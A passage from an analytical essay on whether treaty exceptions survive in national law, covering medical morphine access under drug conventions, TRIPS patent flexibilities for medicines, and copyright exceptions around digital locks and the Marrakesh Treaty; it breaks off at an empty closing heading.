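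Governments usually justify such rules as a way to prevent diversion, the movement of medicines from hospitals and pharmacies to the illegal market. The INCB has noted that diversion of medical opioids is relatively rare, though strict rules may be one reason for this. But some drug authorities and health systems impose tighter restrictions than their own regulations require, and these are harder to defend as a legal obligation.

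### How unequal access is, and why

INCB (2026) reports that consumption of morphine and other opioid painkillers remains heavily concentrated in North America and Europe. The board measures consumption in standard daily doses per million inhabitants per day and regards 200 as minimally adequate. *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), published by IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, cites figures from the board's previous report of 27,709 for the United States and 92 for Namibia. The American figure is not a target, given that country's epidemic of opioid addiction.

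More recent UN data show that the gap in opioid availability between richer and poorer countries is wide but narrowing. According to UNODC's *Opioids for Medical Use*, availability per head rose by 263 per cent in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024 and fell by 15 per cent in high-income countries. Poorer countries still had less than 6 per cent as much per head as high-income countries. Health Policy Watch's *Half a million dead, one in twelve treated*, citing the UN's *World Drug Report*, puts availability in West and Central Africa, the worst-supplied region, at 25 daily doses per million people, compared with nearly 18,000 in high-income countries. Availability in poorer countries more than tripled while the Single Convention stayed the same, so the treaty does not by itself keep supply low.

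The INCB rules out a shortage of raw material as the explanation for poor access to morphine. Most of the world's morphine is used to make codeine and other substances. Only 33,547 kg a year goes directly to palliative care, and low- and middle-income countries consume 4,750 kg of that. The board puts the minimum need at 43,000 kg.

Some governments may underestimate what their patients need. Every year each government must send the INCB an estimate of the drugs it requires for medicine and science. *Does the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) sufficiently prioritise enablement of access* explains that this estimate becomes an upper limit on stocks and trade. Suppose a ministry reports 5 kg of morphine because its hospitals used 5 kg last year, although their patients needed 100 kg. Importers must then stay within 5 kg, the hospitals use 5 kg again, and the ministry has the same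 evidence for next year's estimate. The Convention lets the ministry submit a higher figure at any time, but someone must first notice that the estimate is too low. An official who underestimates need can therefore narrow the medical exception without changing the statute.

Cost can have the same effect even where the law is favourable. Uganda's statute met three of the four criteria, yet officials and practitioners interviewed for *The legal needs of people receiving palliative care in Uganda* described the country's difficulties in procuring opioids as mainly financial. Manufacturers may also avoid cheap morphine because it earns them too little. The *World Drug Report* also lists weak supply chains, untrained health workers and fear of addiction as barriers. The United States statute contains no duty to supply, yet the country's opioid consumption per head is very high. Comparing the wording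 of countries' laws would therefore explain little of the inequality in access.

Even so, there is some evidence that control matters. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP, 2025) reports that three drugs, tramadol, tapentadol and codeine, account for 87.7 per cent of opioid consumption in low- and middle-income countries, adjusted for strength. Many of these countries have not controlled tramadol, and the Single Convention applies lighter rules to many codeine preparations than to morphine. Poor countries evidently can buy and distribute some opioids, and these tend to be the ones under lighter control. But doctors also fear weaker opioids less, and manufacturers may find them more profitable, so lighter control does not fully explain the pattern.

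Prescribers' fear is the hardest cause to separate from the law, because enforcement can produce it. The United States passed the Harrison Act in 1914 to carry out an earlier opium treaty. In *The Harrison Anti-Narcotic Law* (1915), Alexander, a federal prosecutor in Georgia, assured doctors that the Act left the amount of morphine a patient needed to their honest judgement. The Treasury, which administered the Act, decided that it barred doctors from prescribing narcotics to treat addiction, and *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* recounts that the Supreme Court upheld this view in 1919. Agents prosecuted doctors and closed clinics. According to *At a Crossroads*, doctors became reluctant to prescribe opiates even to patients with legitimate pain. A survey of those doctors would have recorded "fear" as the obstacle, even though the fear came from how the government applied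 the Act.

### Countries that made more room

India offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. Its 1985 Act combined long minimum sentences with each state's own licensing rules, and hospitals came to need several permits at once. Medical use of morphine fell steeply over the following years. In 2014 parliament amended the Act to create a class of "essential narcotic drugs" under a single set of national rules. The 1985 Act had met two of the criteria used by Husain and colleagues, so those two are poor indicators of whether a hospital can get morphine.

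Other governments removed particular obstacles. Romania replaced its restrictive law in 2005, and Uganda changed its rules in 2004 to let specially trained nurses prescribe morphine, a sensible step in a country with few doctors. Uganda's continuing money problems suggest that such reforms make supply possible but do not provide the money for it.

Heroin is the more surprising case, because the Convention invites states to ban it even as a medicine. *Illegal Drugs Laws* lists heroin in Schedule 2 in Britain and Schedule I in the United States. British doctors may prescribe it for severe pain, and some are specially licensed to prescribe it for addiction, but American doctors may not prescribe it at all. Switzerland began supervised heroin treatment for addiction in 1994, and its voters approved a permanent legal basis in 2008. All three countries are parties to the Convention and comply with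 it on this point.

### The constitutional clause of 1988

In 1988 governments added a convention against drug trafficking. Its Article 3(2) requires each party to make it a crime to possess, buy or grow drugs for personal consumption when this is contrary to the earlier conventions, so a patient with a valid prescription remains outside the offence. This duty is subject to each party's "constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". The core duty to punish trafficking, in Article 3(1), lacks that qualification. A state whose constitution protects private drug use can therefore leave users unpunished and still comply, though it must prosecute dealers.

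Courts in Colombia and Argentina used this flexibility. In 1994, Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down the penalties for carrying a personal dose, ruling that they violated the right to free development of personality. In *Arriola* (2009), Argentina's Supreme Court held that punishing adults who possess cannabis for their own use, without endangering others, violates the constitutional protection of private acts. It cited the qualification in Article 3(2) to show that its ruling was compatible with the treaty.

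Governments relied on the qualification as well. When Germany ratified the convention, it declared its understanding that the "basic concepts" of its legal system could change. In 2024 it ended penalties for adults who possess limited amounts of cannabis. Portugal was more cautious in 2001, when it kept its ban on possessing drugs for personal use but made possession an administrative offence instead of a crime. Bolivia evidently did not trust the general wording to protect people who chew coca leaf, a traditional practice there, and entered an express reservation to Article 3(2).

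Many other countries punish personal possession without using the clause. Britain kept the possession offence already in its 1971 drug statute. Sweden made drug consumption itself a crime in 1988 and added imprisonment in 1993, although Article 3(2) does not mention consumption. The Philippines punishes both use and possession under a 2002 statute. These laws do not breach the convention, because Article 24 permits stricter measures, much as Article 39 of the older treaty does.

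The clause itself did not free defendants in Colombia and Argentina. Judges would probably have reached the same result from the constitution alone, but the clause meant that their rulings did not put the state in breach of the treaty. Defendants also had a strong reason to raise the constitutional argument and a court that could set a statute aside, whereas a cancer patient who cannot get morphine usually has no prosecution to contest. Constitutional protection can also change. In 2009 Colombia's congress amended the constitution to prohibit possessing and consuming drugs without a prescription, though the courts continued to shield users from criminal punishment.

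The clause also does not cover a legal market. In 2018 Canada legalised the sale of cannabis for non-medical use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to limit drugs to medical and scientific purposes. This is under-implementation of the treaties, the opposite of what happened to morphine. The INCB reports that governments increasingly disagree over how the conventions apply to non-medical cannabis.

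## What happened to the patent flexibilities of the TRIPS Agreement?

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, selling or importing an invention for a limited period. This keeps generic copies of a new drug off the market and its price high, which can put newer medicines, such as those for HIV or cancer, out of reach. Patents have little to do with the shortage of morphine, which chemists first isolated two centuries ago. In the middle of the twentieth century, half the parties to the main international patent treaty refused patents on medicines, farm technologies or both, according to *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker et al., 2025).

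Most countries lost that freedom through the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which was part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO).

### What TRIPS requires and what it leaves open

TRIPS obliges WTO members to offer patents in every field of technology, including medicine, for at least 20 years. If a member falls short, another member can bring a complaint, and the WTO can authorise trade sanctions. This protection is a minimum standard, and under Article 1.1 members "may, but shall not be obliged to" give more. Nearly all the exceptions are optional, so members need not include them in national law.

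States rarely complain that another state protects patents too strongly. India and Brazil did so in 2010, after Dutch customs officers seized Indian generics bound for Brazil, but they were defending their own trade. As with morphine, other states have no such stake in whether a country's own patients can get medicines.

Some of the flexibility comes from terms that TRIPS does not define. An invention must be new and involve an "inventive step", but each country decides how large that step has to be. Each country also decides when a patent holder loses control over goods it has sold. Suppose a company sells a drug for $10 in one country and $2 in another. If the first country's law ends the company's control after a sale anywhere in the world, its pharmacies can import the $2 packs, which is called parallel importing.

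Article 30 permits limited exceptions to patent rights. A research exception lets scientists experiment with a patented invention. A regulatory-review exception lets a generic manufacturer make test batches and apply for marketing approval before the patent expires. Without it, a manufacturer that needs two years to win approval cannot start until expiry, and the patent holder gets two more years without competition.

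Under Article 31 a government can grant a compulsory licence, which allows someone to make, import or sell a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Governments choose the grounds but must follow a procedure. The applicant normally has to ask the patent holder for a licence on reasonable terms first, except in an emergency or when the government wants the product for its own non-commercial use. The government must judge the request on its merits, limit the licence to its purpose and make sure the patent holder receives adequate payment. The patent holder must be able to have a court or another higher authority review the decision.

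Article 31 also requires a licensee to supply mainly the home market. This is a problem for countries without drug factories, because a foreign licensee can export only the smaller part of its output. WTO members agreed on an exception in 2003 and later added it to the treaty as Article 31bis. It requires separate licences for each country and product, several notifications, and distinctive packaging or colouring. Baker and colleagues count one use in 21 years, so a legislator who leaves the exception out of national law loses little.

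The most generous flexibility is for the least-developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest states. Article 66.1 lets them delay most TRIPS duties, and the WTO has extended the deadline repeatedly. They do not have to grant patents on medicines until 2033, unless they leave the category sooner.

### What national laws kept

*The TRIPS Implementation Game* (Deere 2008) compares how the WTO's 106 developing members implemented the agreement between 1995 and 2007. Over a third put a broad range of "TRIPS-plus" provisions into their laws, which give stronger protection than TRIPS requires. More than half of that group were least-developed countries, which implies that it included at least 19 of the 32 least-developed members and a much smaller share of the other 74. Economists would have predicted the reverse, because poor countries buy patented goods and rarely sell them.

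Oddly, almost half of the 30 least-developed countries that were founding WTO members passed laws to comply well before their original deadline of 2006, while almost half of the 73 developing countries that had to comply by 2000 were late with at least some of their legislation. These totals are approximate because Deere wanted to illustrate the range of approaches and does not offer a definitive legal assessment of each country.

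Two later surveys counted particular flexibilities. *Eighteen Years After Doha* (Vawda and Shozi, 2020) examined the patent laws of 28 mainly English-speaking African states, 15 of them least-developed countries. Baker and colleagues studied the compulsory-licence laws of 15 middle-income countries, including Algeria and Ukraine, and also cite McGivern's 2023 survey of 187 countries.

| Flexibility | Sample | Laws that include it | Source |
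|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licences of some kind | 187 countries | 176 | McGivern |
| Compulsory licences to import or export medicines (Article 31bis) | 187 countries | 72 | McGivern |
| The same, adopted more fully | 15 middle-income countries | 6 | Baker and colleagues |
| A health-related ground for compulsory licences | 15 middle-income countries | 13 | Baker and colleagues |
| A health or emergency ground for compulsory licences | 28 African states | 20 | Vawda and Shozi |
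| Research exception | 28 African states | 20 | Vawda and Shozi |
| Regulatory-review exception | 28 African states | 12 | Vawda and Shozi |
| Parallel imports from any country | 28 African states | 12 | Vawda and Shozi |
| No patents on medicines | 15 least-developed African states | 5 | Vawda and Shozi |

The African figures could be off by one or two. For example, Vawda and Shozi write that Liberia has a regulatory-review exception and allows parallel imports, but their table shows neither.

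Compulsory licences are in almost every patent law, probably because they are old. An international convention has provided for them since 1925, and African countries inherited them from colonial statutes. The regulatory-review exception is much younger, so a country has it only if its lawmakers thought to add it.

Nine of the 15 least-developed African states let companies patent medicines long before they had to. In six of the nine, the statute dates from before 2001, when WTO members agreed on a specific delay for medicines, so legislators cannot have chosen to leave it out. Malawi's statute is from 1958, and for the Comoros Vawda and Shozi list a law of 1844. Only Mozambique, Sierra Leone and Zambia had passed new patent laws since 2001 and still allowed patents on medicines.

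Burundi lost the flexibility to exclude medicines from patents because of how it drafted its law. Its 2009 law excluded them "up until January 1, 2016", the WTO deadline at the time. The WTO later extended the deadline to 2033, but the date in Burundi's law did not change. Liberia's drafters avoided this problem by adding a reference to any later extension.

Baker and colleagues found that none of the 15 countries they studied had made full use of Article 31, which covers compulsory licences. Only Argentina and Ecuador limit how long the negotiation with a patent holder may last, and only five countries stop a court from suspending a licence while the patent holder challenges it. Five of the 15 have no general public-interest ground for granting a licence.

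The countries come from a list of middle-income countries that the drug company Gilead had left out of a 2014 licence for hepatitis C medicines, so they are not a random sample. The scoring system also rewards long lists, so a low score can reflect brief drafting. A statute that allowed licences simply "in the public interest" would earn three of the ten points for that category, although a minister could use those words to license almost any medicine.

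### Colombia's extra conditions

Colombia has the highest average score for the breadth of its grounds for compulsory licences. It allows them if a product is too expensive, if supply is insufficient, or if public health requires it, among other reasons. But it did not issue one until 2024.

If the Colombian government wanted to buy a generic HIV drug for public clinics, under TRIPS it could authorise a supplier at once, inform the patent holder and pay compensation. The patent holder could then ask a court to review the decision. Colombian law requires the government to first declare a public interest through a separate procedure. TRIPS requires only that review be available, but according to Baker and colleagues, even a public body in Colombia also needs a judge's authorisation beforehand.

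A private company can instead apply for a licence on the ground that the patent holder is not meeting demand. Under this kind of licence, the company must manufacture the drug in Colombia rather than import it. TRIPS does not contain this condition, which makes the licence useless if no Colombian factory can make the drug.

Civil society groups tested the system with several drugs. For the cancer drug imatinib, the government declared a public interest but only limited the price after objections from the patent holder Novartis and members of the US Congress. It refused to make a declaration for the HIV drug Kaletra. The health ministry left a petition on hepatitis C medicines unreviewed for six years. In 2024 the government issued the first licence, for the HIV drug dolutegravir, which it had predicted would bring savings of up to 90 per cent. The patent holders have challenged the licence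 in court.

The extra conditions cannot be the whole explanation, though. Colombia's law on compulsory licences comes mainly from the common rules of the Andean Community, a regional bloc to which Ecuador also belongs. Yet Ecuador, whose government wanted to use compulsory licences, issued at least eight between 2010 and 2014, for drugs to treat HIV, cancer and arthritis and for drugs used in kidney transplants. Colombia's procedures gave opponents more opportunities to stop a licence, but these procedures mattered most when the government was already hesitating.

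Some African states restricted parallel imports. Kenya's 2001 law allowed anyone to import a product that was on the market in any country, and aid groups used it to bring in generic HIV drugs. In 2008 a tribunal rejected an importer's attempt to rely on the clause against the drug company Pfizer. The legislature then limited the clause to goods sold by the patent owner or with its express consent. South Africa kept its provision on parallel imports after 39 drug companies and trade associations sued to stop it, but the government then wrote regulations so onerous that nobody has used it. In Rwanda parallel imports depend on a minister's decision.

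### Trade agreements and trade pressure

Trade agreements have replaced some TRIPS flexibilities with duties. Baker and colleagues find that agreements with the United States and the European Union mostly leave the rules on compulsory licences alone but often require data exclusivity. A regulator normally approves a generic by relying on the original company's clinical trials, and data exclusivity forbids this for several years. During that time, a manufacturer with a compulsory licence can make the drug but cannot sell it unless it repeats the trials. In Romania, a 2015 request for a licence on hepatitis C medicines failed because of data exclusivity, which a comparison of compulsory-licence clauses would not have shown. The exclusivity there came from EU law, not a trade agreement.

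The United States also checks its partners' laws before an agreement takes effect, a step known as certification. The statutes approving these agreements, such as the one for Peru, allow the president to bring an agreement into force only after determining that the partner has taken the measures needed to comply. A partner's parliament therefore writes its patent law while the United States is still deciding whether that law is good enough. The Central American agreement took effect for El Salvador in March 2006 but for Costa Rica only in January 2009, after its legislature had passed a series of implementing laws. At this stage, American officials have good reason to ask for missing protections but little reason to ask for missing exceptions. It is hard to know how many exceptions partners gave up this way, because much of the negotiation is private.

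Outside trade agreements, the United States reviews other countries' intellectual property rules in its annual Special 301 report, which can lead to sanctions. Thailand found that even lawful use of a flexibility could bring a penalty. Between 2006 and 2008 it issued seven government-use licences for HIV, heart disease and cancer drugs. The patent holders said the licences violated TRIPS, but no government complained to the WTO, and the head of the World Health Organization confirmed that they were legal. The United States still put Thailand on the report's Priority Watch List in 2007 and 2008, and the drug company Abbott withdrew its applications to register new medicines there.

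The earlier calculation about the toxin treaty, which set the value *v* of the conduct against a probability *p* of censure *c*, needs an extra term for this. If a foreign government imposes a cost *t* whether or not the treaty allows the conduct, keeping the exception is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)\,v > p\,c + t$$

Legal certainty reduces *p* to zero, so the condition becomes *v* > *t*. By one estimate, the Thai licences saved the government about $370 million and let 84,158 more patients get the medicines over five years. Thailand evidently thought the licences were worthwhile at the time, but it has issued none since 2008. Researchers attribute this partly to fear of reprisals and partly to drug companies becoming more willing to negotiate prices or license voluntarily.

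Better wording in the treaty would lower *p* but not *t*. WTO members tried to settle the legal question in 2001 with the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that each country may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences, but Thailand still ran into trouble five years later.

The United States kept a very broad version of this exception for itself. American law lets government contractors use patented inventions without the patent holder's permission, and the holder can only sue for compensation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government gave this authority to dozens of suppliers and stopped opposing other countries' compulsory licences in its Special 301 reports.

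### Regional offices and technical assistance

Trade pressure explains little about French-speaking Africa's patent rules. Deere found that the poorest countries there did not face the direct economic pressure that others did, yet adopted very strong patent rules well before their deadlines. She attributes this to weak national capacity, foreign training and advice, and a shared regional system. The system's seventeen mostly French-speaking states share a body of patent law and a patent office, OAPI, so if the common text omits a flexibility, all of them lose it.

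English-speaking countries have a looser arrangement. Members of the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO) keep their own patent laws, but outside Kenya, companies file more than 94 per cent of applications through the regional office. When ARIPO approves a patent, a member has six months to object. If its officials are too busy to reply, the patent takes effect there by default.

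Uganda, Liberia and Rwanda exclude medicines from patents, but companies can obtain medicine patents for these countries through the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO). Vawda and Shozi think that such patents are probably invalid under national law, but an importer who sees a patent certificate may still decide not to risk a lawsuit. The flexibility is still in the statute, but it depends on an official meeting a deadline for every patent.

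Technical assistance is harder to assess. Few developing countries had experts on TRIPS, and Deere estimates that no more than twenty of these countries could follow the original negotiations closely. Developing countries relied on advice from rich countries and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which administers most international patent treaties. Much of this advice favoured fast compliance and strong protection. National patent offices received most of the training and often guided the drafting of laws, while health ministries had less say. Other UN bodies and campaign groups gave advice that encouraged governments to use the flexibilities.

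The countries that used the most flexibilities had involved several ministries and outside experts in their reforms, and those most active in the TRIPS negotiations used the flexibilities in the most targeted way. This supports the explanation that countries used fewer flexibilities because they lacked staff and expertise, which the EU evidence did not support. But well-staffed governments may also have been better able to resist trade pressure, so the effect of expertise is hard to isolate.

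### Governments that wanted stronger protection

Some governments had their own reasons for going beyond TRIPS. Supporters argued that strong patents would attract foreign investment, encourage local innovation and bring in new technology. Deere found that as their economies developed, some countries came to see stronger protection as useful for particular industries. South Africa, for instance, extended patent protection for biotechnology beyond the TRIPS minimum while keeping safeguards for essential medicines. Brazil adopted broad grounds for compulsory licences but a longer copyright term than TRIPS requires. These look like deliberate choices, since a government simply giving in to pressure would probably not have defended its position on medicines.

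This explanation works less well for the poorest countries. Most had few inventors to protect, and Deere reports evidence that any economic return was very distant. Some of their governments may have believed the promises of investment anyway. Others may have passed strict laws to please donors without intending to enforce them. If so, some of the over-implementation in Deere's survey existed mainly on paper.

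### Countries that used the flexibilities

India waited until 2005, the last year TRIPS allowed, to grant patents on medicines themselves. It then used the undefined terms in TRIPS to set a high standard for them. Section 3(d) of its Patents Act bars patents on new uses of a known substance, and on new forms of it unless they are more effective. The aim is to prevent "evergreening", in which a company extends its monopoly by patenting small changes to an old drug. In 2013 India's Supreme Court upheld the refusal of a patent on a new crystalline form of imatinib, so India did not need a compulsory licence for the drug. Colombia, which had granted Novartis a patent on it in 2012, spent years arguing over such a licence.

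Few African countries have copied this approach. Namibia has a similar clause, and Zambia and Zanzibar exclude new uses of known products. Most others repeat the general criteria of TRIPS without defining them. Countries also need examiners to apply a high standard, and South Africa, for one, checked only whether applications were formally complete.

The TRIPS Flexibilities Database, maintained by Medicines Law & Policy, lists 100 attempts worldwide to use compulsory or government-use licences between 2001 and 2016. Governments went ahead with 81 per cent of them, and 78 per cent concerned HIV medicines. The database lists 26 cases in 14 African countries, though Vawda and Shozi say most ended in a voluntary licence. A company may agree to a voluntary licence because it expects a compulsory one otherwise, so the exception can help patients even if the government never completes the procedure.

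The database also lists 40 occasions on which 28 African countries relied on the delay for least-developed countries, mainly to obtain HIV drugs. All nine of the least-developed states whose laws allow medicine patents are on that list. At least six of them already had those laws in force when they used the delay. Gambia, for example, used it in 2004 and 2007, although its 1989 law made medicines patentable.

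These governments benefited from a treaty flexibility that their own statutes did not contain, apparently because nobody enforced the patents against them. Surveys of statutes therefore overstate what patients lost during the HIV crisis. But importers of generics without government backing cannot count on patent holders to hold off, since a patent holder could sue under the national statute and the delay that TRIPS allows might be no defence.

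## Do exceptions survive better when a treaty makes them compulsory?

TRIPS permits most of its exceptions without requiring them, so its record cannot show how compulsory exceptions would have fared. Two copyright treaties administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) allow a rough comparison. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 lets states make exceptions to authors' rights, while the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 obliges them to make one for people who cannot read ordinary print.

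### A ceiling on exceptions but no floor

Copyright lets authors control who copies and distributes their works, and national laws make exceptions for uses such as teaching and criticism. When digital copying became cheap, copyright owners began to put digital locks on their works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty requires states to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who break these locks.

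Under Article 10, by contrast, states "may" make exceptions, but only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests (the three-step test). A state can therefore breach Article 10 by making an exception too broad, but not by leaving one out. The negotiators added a statement that also permits but does not require states to carry their existing exceptions into the digital environment and devise new ones.

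The duty to protect locks is itself limited, because Article 11 covers only locks that restrict acts which are not "authorized by the authors concerned or permitted by law". Suppose the lock on a film stops both a pirate who wants to sell copies and a lecturer who wants to show her class two minutes of it, which her country's copyright law allows. One can read Article 11 as requiring the state to act only against the pirate, because the law permits what the lecturer wants to do. But one can also argue that the lock qualifies for protection against everyone because it restricts some unlawful copying. On either reading, the state is free to forbid the lecturer to break the lock, since nothing in Articles 10 and 11 requires it to let her.

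### Section 1201 and its three-yearly exemptions

The United States implemented Article 11 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, bans breaking a lock that controls access to a work. It defines this as bypassing the lock "without the authority of the copyright owner". The definition omits the treaty's other category, acts "permitted by law".

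American law has a broad exception called fair use, which covers much teaching, criticism and research. Section 1201 preserves it as a defence to copyright infringement but makes breaking a lock a separate violation. Read literally, the statute makes the lecturer liable for breaking the lock even if fair use allows her to copy the clip. A court could then award the copyright owner between $200 and $2,500 for each lock she broke, even if the owner had lost nothing.

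Breaking a lock is a crime only if done wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The lecturer would not be criminally liable, but a technician who charges a hospital to repair a scanner could be if she has to break the lock on its software, even if the repair infringes no copyright. She could go to prison for up to five years for a first offence.

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the statute, but most are narrow. A non-profit library may break a lock only to decide whether to buy a work. A researcher studying encryption must first make a good-faith effort to get permission.

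Congress probably made the ban broad on purpose. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* defends that breadth on behalf of copyright owners. It argues that access controls need protection even where nobody infringes copyright, because they encourage owners to release works online and in new formats. Congress also foresaw that the ban would block lawful uses and created a procedure for exempting them, which the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) calls a "fail-safe" mechanism.

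Every three years, the Copyright Office accepts petitions for exemptions. It groups the requests into classes of works, invites comments from supporters and opponents, and may hold hearings. The head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights, then consults the Department of Commerce and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the exemptions as a regulation. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to harm lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. The Librarian must also consider how an exemption would affect the market for the works.

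An exemption lasts three years, and keeping it requires another petition. The Office has a shorter procedure for renewals that nobody seriously opposes, and in 2024 the Register recommended renewing every exemption that someone had petitioned to renew. But nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let people with physical disabilities break the locks on video games to use other controllers, so it was due to lapse without anyone having to prove that it did any harm.

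The current exemptions run until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents of that exemption raised a serious objection, so its supporters must argue for it again with new evidence. If they fail, the hospital technician will lose her protection.

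Even with an exemption, she may have trouble breaking the lock. Section 1201 separately bans making, importing or supplying tools whose main purpose is to break locks, and an exemption from the three-yearly process is no defence to that ban. She can legally break the lock, but nobody can legally sell her the software to do it, and strictly speaking she can't write it herself. Congress avoided this problem in the permanent exemption for encryption research, which allows researchers to develop tools.

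In effect, the US left part of an exception to an official's discretion, though with published criteria and open hearings. The high rate of renewals suggests that the process now works fairly well for established users with an organisation to file their petitions. Exemptions for new uses are harder to get. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused one for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to Stones Law's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption*.

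### What Europe and India made of the same article

The EU's copyright directive of 2001 also left the words "permitted by law" out of its definition of a protected lock. But under Article 6(4), if copyright owners do not voluntarily give the beneficiaries of certain exceptions a way to use those exceptions, member states must take "appropriate measures" to make the owners do so. A film studio may therefore have to give the lecturer an unlocked clip, though she is still not allowed to break the lock herself.

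The legal scholar Dusollier describes Article 6(4) as a safeguard for some exceptions and some users, in limited cases. It covers teaching and disability but not parody. It also excludes works supplied online, on demand and under contract, which matters far more now than in 2001. It protects only exceptions that a country already has in its copyright law, and the directive left nearly all of those optional. Lecturers in a country that never adopted a teaching exception therefore get no protection from it.

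India's 2012 amendment to its Copyright Act kept much closer to the narrow reading of Article 11. Indian Kanoon's *Section 65A in The Copyright Act, 1957* makes breaking a lock a crime only if it is done "with the intention of infringing" an author's rights. A further clause protects anyone acting for a purpose that the Act does not expressly prohibit. The lecturer commits no offence. Someone who breaks the lock for her must record her name, address and purpose, but section 65A does not ban tools.

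| Law | May the lecturer break the lock for a lawful use? | May someone supply her with a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 1201 | Only under an exemption | No, even if she has a three-yearly exemption |
| EU, Article 6 | No, but the state may have to make the owner give her access | No |
| India, section 65A | Yes | Section 65A does not forbid it |

The Indian government maintains that section 65A satisfies the treaty. IP India's *Introduction / Journey of Copyright Registry* states that the 2012 amendments made the Act compliant, and PMIndia's *Cabinet approves accession to WIPO Copyright Treaty, 1996* lists section 65A among the provisions that parliament added for this purpose. Before India joined the treaty in 2018, its officials did a joint study with WIPO. The Cabinet's announcement does not give the study's findings, so it is not evidence that WIPO approved the clause.

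India has a good argument, based on the words "permitted by law", that its law complies with the treaty. A critic could reply that most people who break digital locks use software that somebody else wrote, so a law that does not restrict the suppliers of that software fails to provide "effective" remedies. The treaty has no procedure for settling disputes, so the question may never be resolved.

India could be selective because it passed the law six years before it joined the WIPO Copyright Treaty. IPRMENTLAW's *India Accedes to the WIPO Copyright Treaty* reports that India harmonised its law to the extent it considered "necessary and desirable". Digital locks also had critics in India. In 2010 the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, asked why the country should protect them at all, citing evidence that they do little to reduce infringement.

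The American, European and Indian laws show that a state can carry out Article 11 with or without letting people break a lock for a lawful use. Because these laws are not a representative sample of the treaty's parties, they do not show how often states chose each course.

### The treaty that requires an exception

About 300 million people have a disability that keeps them from reading ordinary print. Some are blind, while others cannot hold a book or move their eyes well enough to read. They need braille, audio or other accessible copies, but copyright law may forbid libraries to make these without permission. Helfer, Land and Okediji report in *Copyright Exceptions Across Borders* that nine in ten of these people live in developing countries, where less than 1 per cent of published material is available in an accessible format.

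Under Article 4 of WIPO's *Marrakesh Treaty to Facilitate Access to Published Works* (2013), states "shall provide in their national copyright laws" an exception for making and distributing accessible copies for print-disabled readers. Articles 5 and 6 require states to allow exports and imports of these copies, so that a library in one country need not record an audiobook that a library elsewhere already has. Article 7 requires states to ensure that legal protection for digital locks does not prevent these readers from benefiting from the exception.

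The treaty leaves two restrictions optional, both of which publishers wanted. A state may require libraries to pay the copyright owner, and it may withdraw the exception for works that the owner already sells in the accessible format on reasonable terms. Under the second restriction, a commercial-availability limit, a library has to search the market before it makes each copy, and risks a lawsuit if it misses an accessible edition already on sale.

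Helfer and colleagues found that, by early 2020, 51 countries had passed implementing laws and 35 had joined the treaty without doing so. The count includes all 28 countries then in the EU, though a few had not finished implementing the treaty. Separating the EU countries from the rest is more informative because they were carrying out an EU directive.

| Early 2020 | EU members | Other countries |
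|---|---|---|
| Bound by the treaty | 28 | 58 |
| Passed an implementing law | 28 | 23 |
| Added the commercial-availability limit | 0 | 6 |
| Added a payment requirement | 4 | 1 |

Outside the EU, most countries bound by a compulsory exception had not yet enacted it. Many had joined only in 2019 or 2020 and may have needed more time. Others may have wanted to avoid a fight between publishers and libraries. About half of the countries without a new law had an older exception, but it was often narrower. Nigeria's covered only blind people, and South Korea's and Uganda's covered only braille. The older laws most often lacked permission to import and export copies.

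Helfer and colleagues conclude that very few of the countries that legislated added the optional restrictions. This is true of the whole group, but the EU directive prohibited its members from adding the commercial-availability limit. Of the 23 other countries, six (about a quarter) added it: Australia, Canada, Japan, Liberia, Malawi and Singapore. Five countries in the whole group required payment: Singapore, Austria, Germany, Denmark and Finland, the last two only for audiobooks.

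New Zealand, by contrast, removed its existing commercial-availability limit. Publishers and authors told the ministry in charge that they would lose sales without it, while most other respondents said the limit would deter libraries. Neither side had evidence, so the ministry recommended keeping the limit. A parliamentary committee overruled it, partly because accessible copies are so expensive to make that libraries already have a strong reason to look for one on sale first. With so little evidence, the result depended on which side had to prove its case. In the American process for digital locks, the people who want an exception have the burden of proof.

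### Did readers get more books?

Libraries began to exchange books even where national law had not yet implemented the Marrakesh Treaty. Brazil, Chile and Argentina exchanged accessible books on 30 September 2016, the day the treaty came into force, although none of their copyright laws authorised imports or exports. Bookshare, an online library with more than 700,000 accessible e-books, appears to serve members in other treaty countries whether or not those countries have passed a law. The poorest countries' use of the TRIPS delay for medicines also worked without a matching national statute. The American and New Zealand laws help by allowing exports to any treaty country, so a library sending books from either country at least knows that the export is legal.

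None of this shows how many more books readers received. Bookshare's total covers its whole collection, not just what the treaty added. Helfer and colleagues describe the early exchanges but do not compare supply before and after a country joined. They also write, without giving figures, that the misuse publishers feared has not materialised. They wrote the World Blind Union's guide to the treaty, in which they urge governments to reject both optional restrictions, so they are not neutral. That doesn't make their counts of national laws wrong, but it is a reason to want independent figures on books.

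Digital locks can still obstruct a compulsory exception. Blind readers in the United States rely on one of the exemptions granted every three years to break the locks on e-books. Their exemption has survived, unlike the one for disabled video-game players, whom the Marrakesh Treaty does not cover. The treaty may explain the difference, but print-disabled readers also have well-organised groups to file their petitions.

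### How much did the wording matter?

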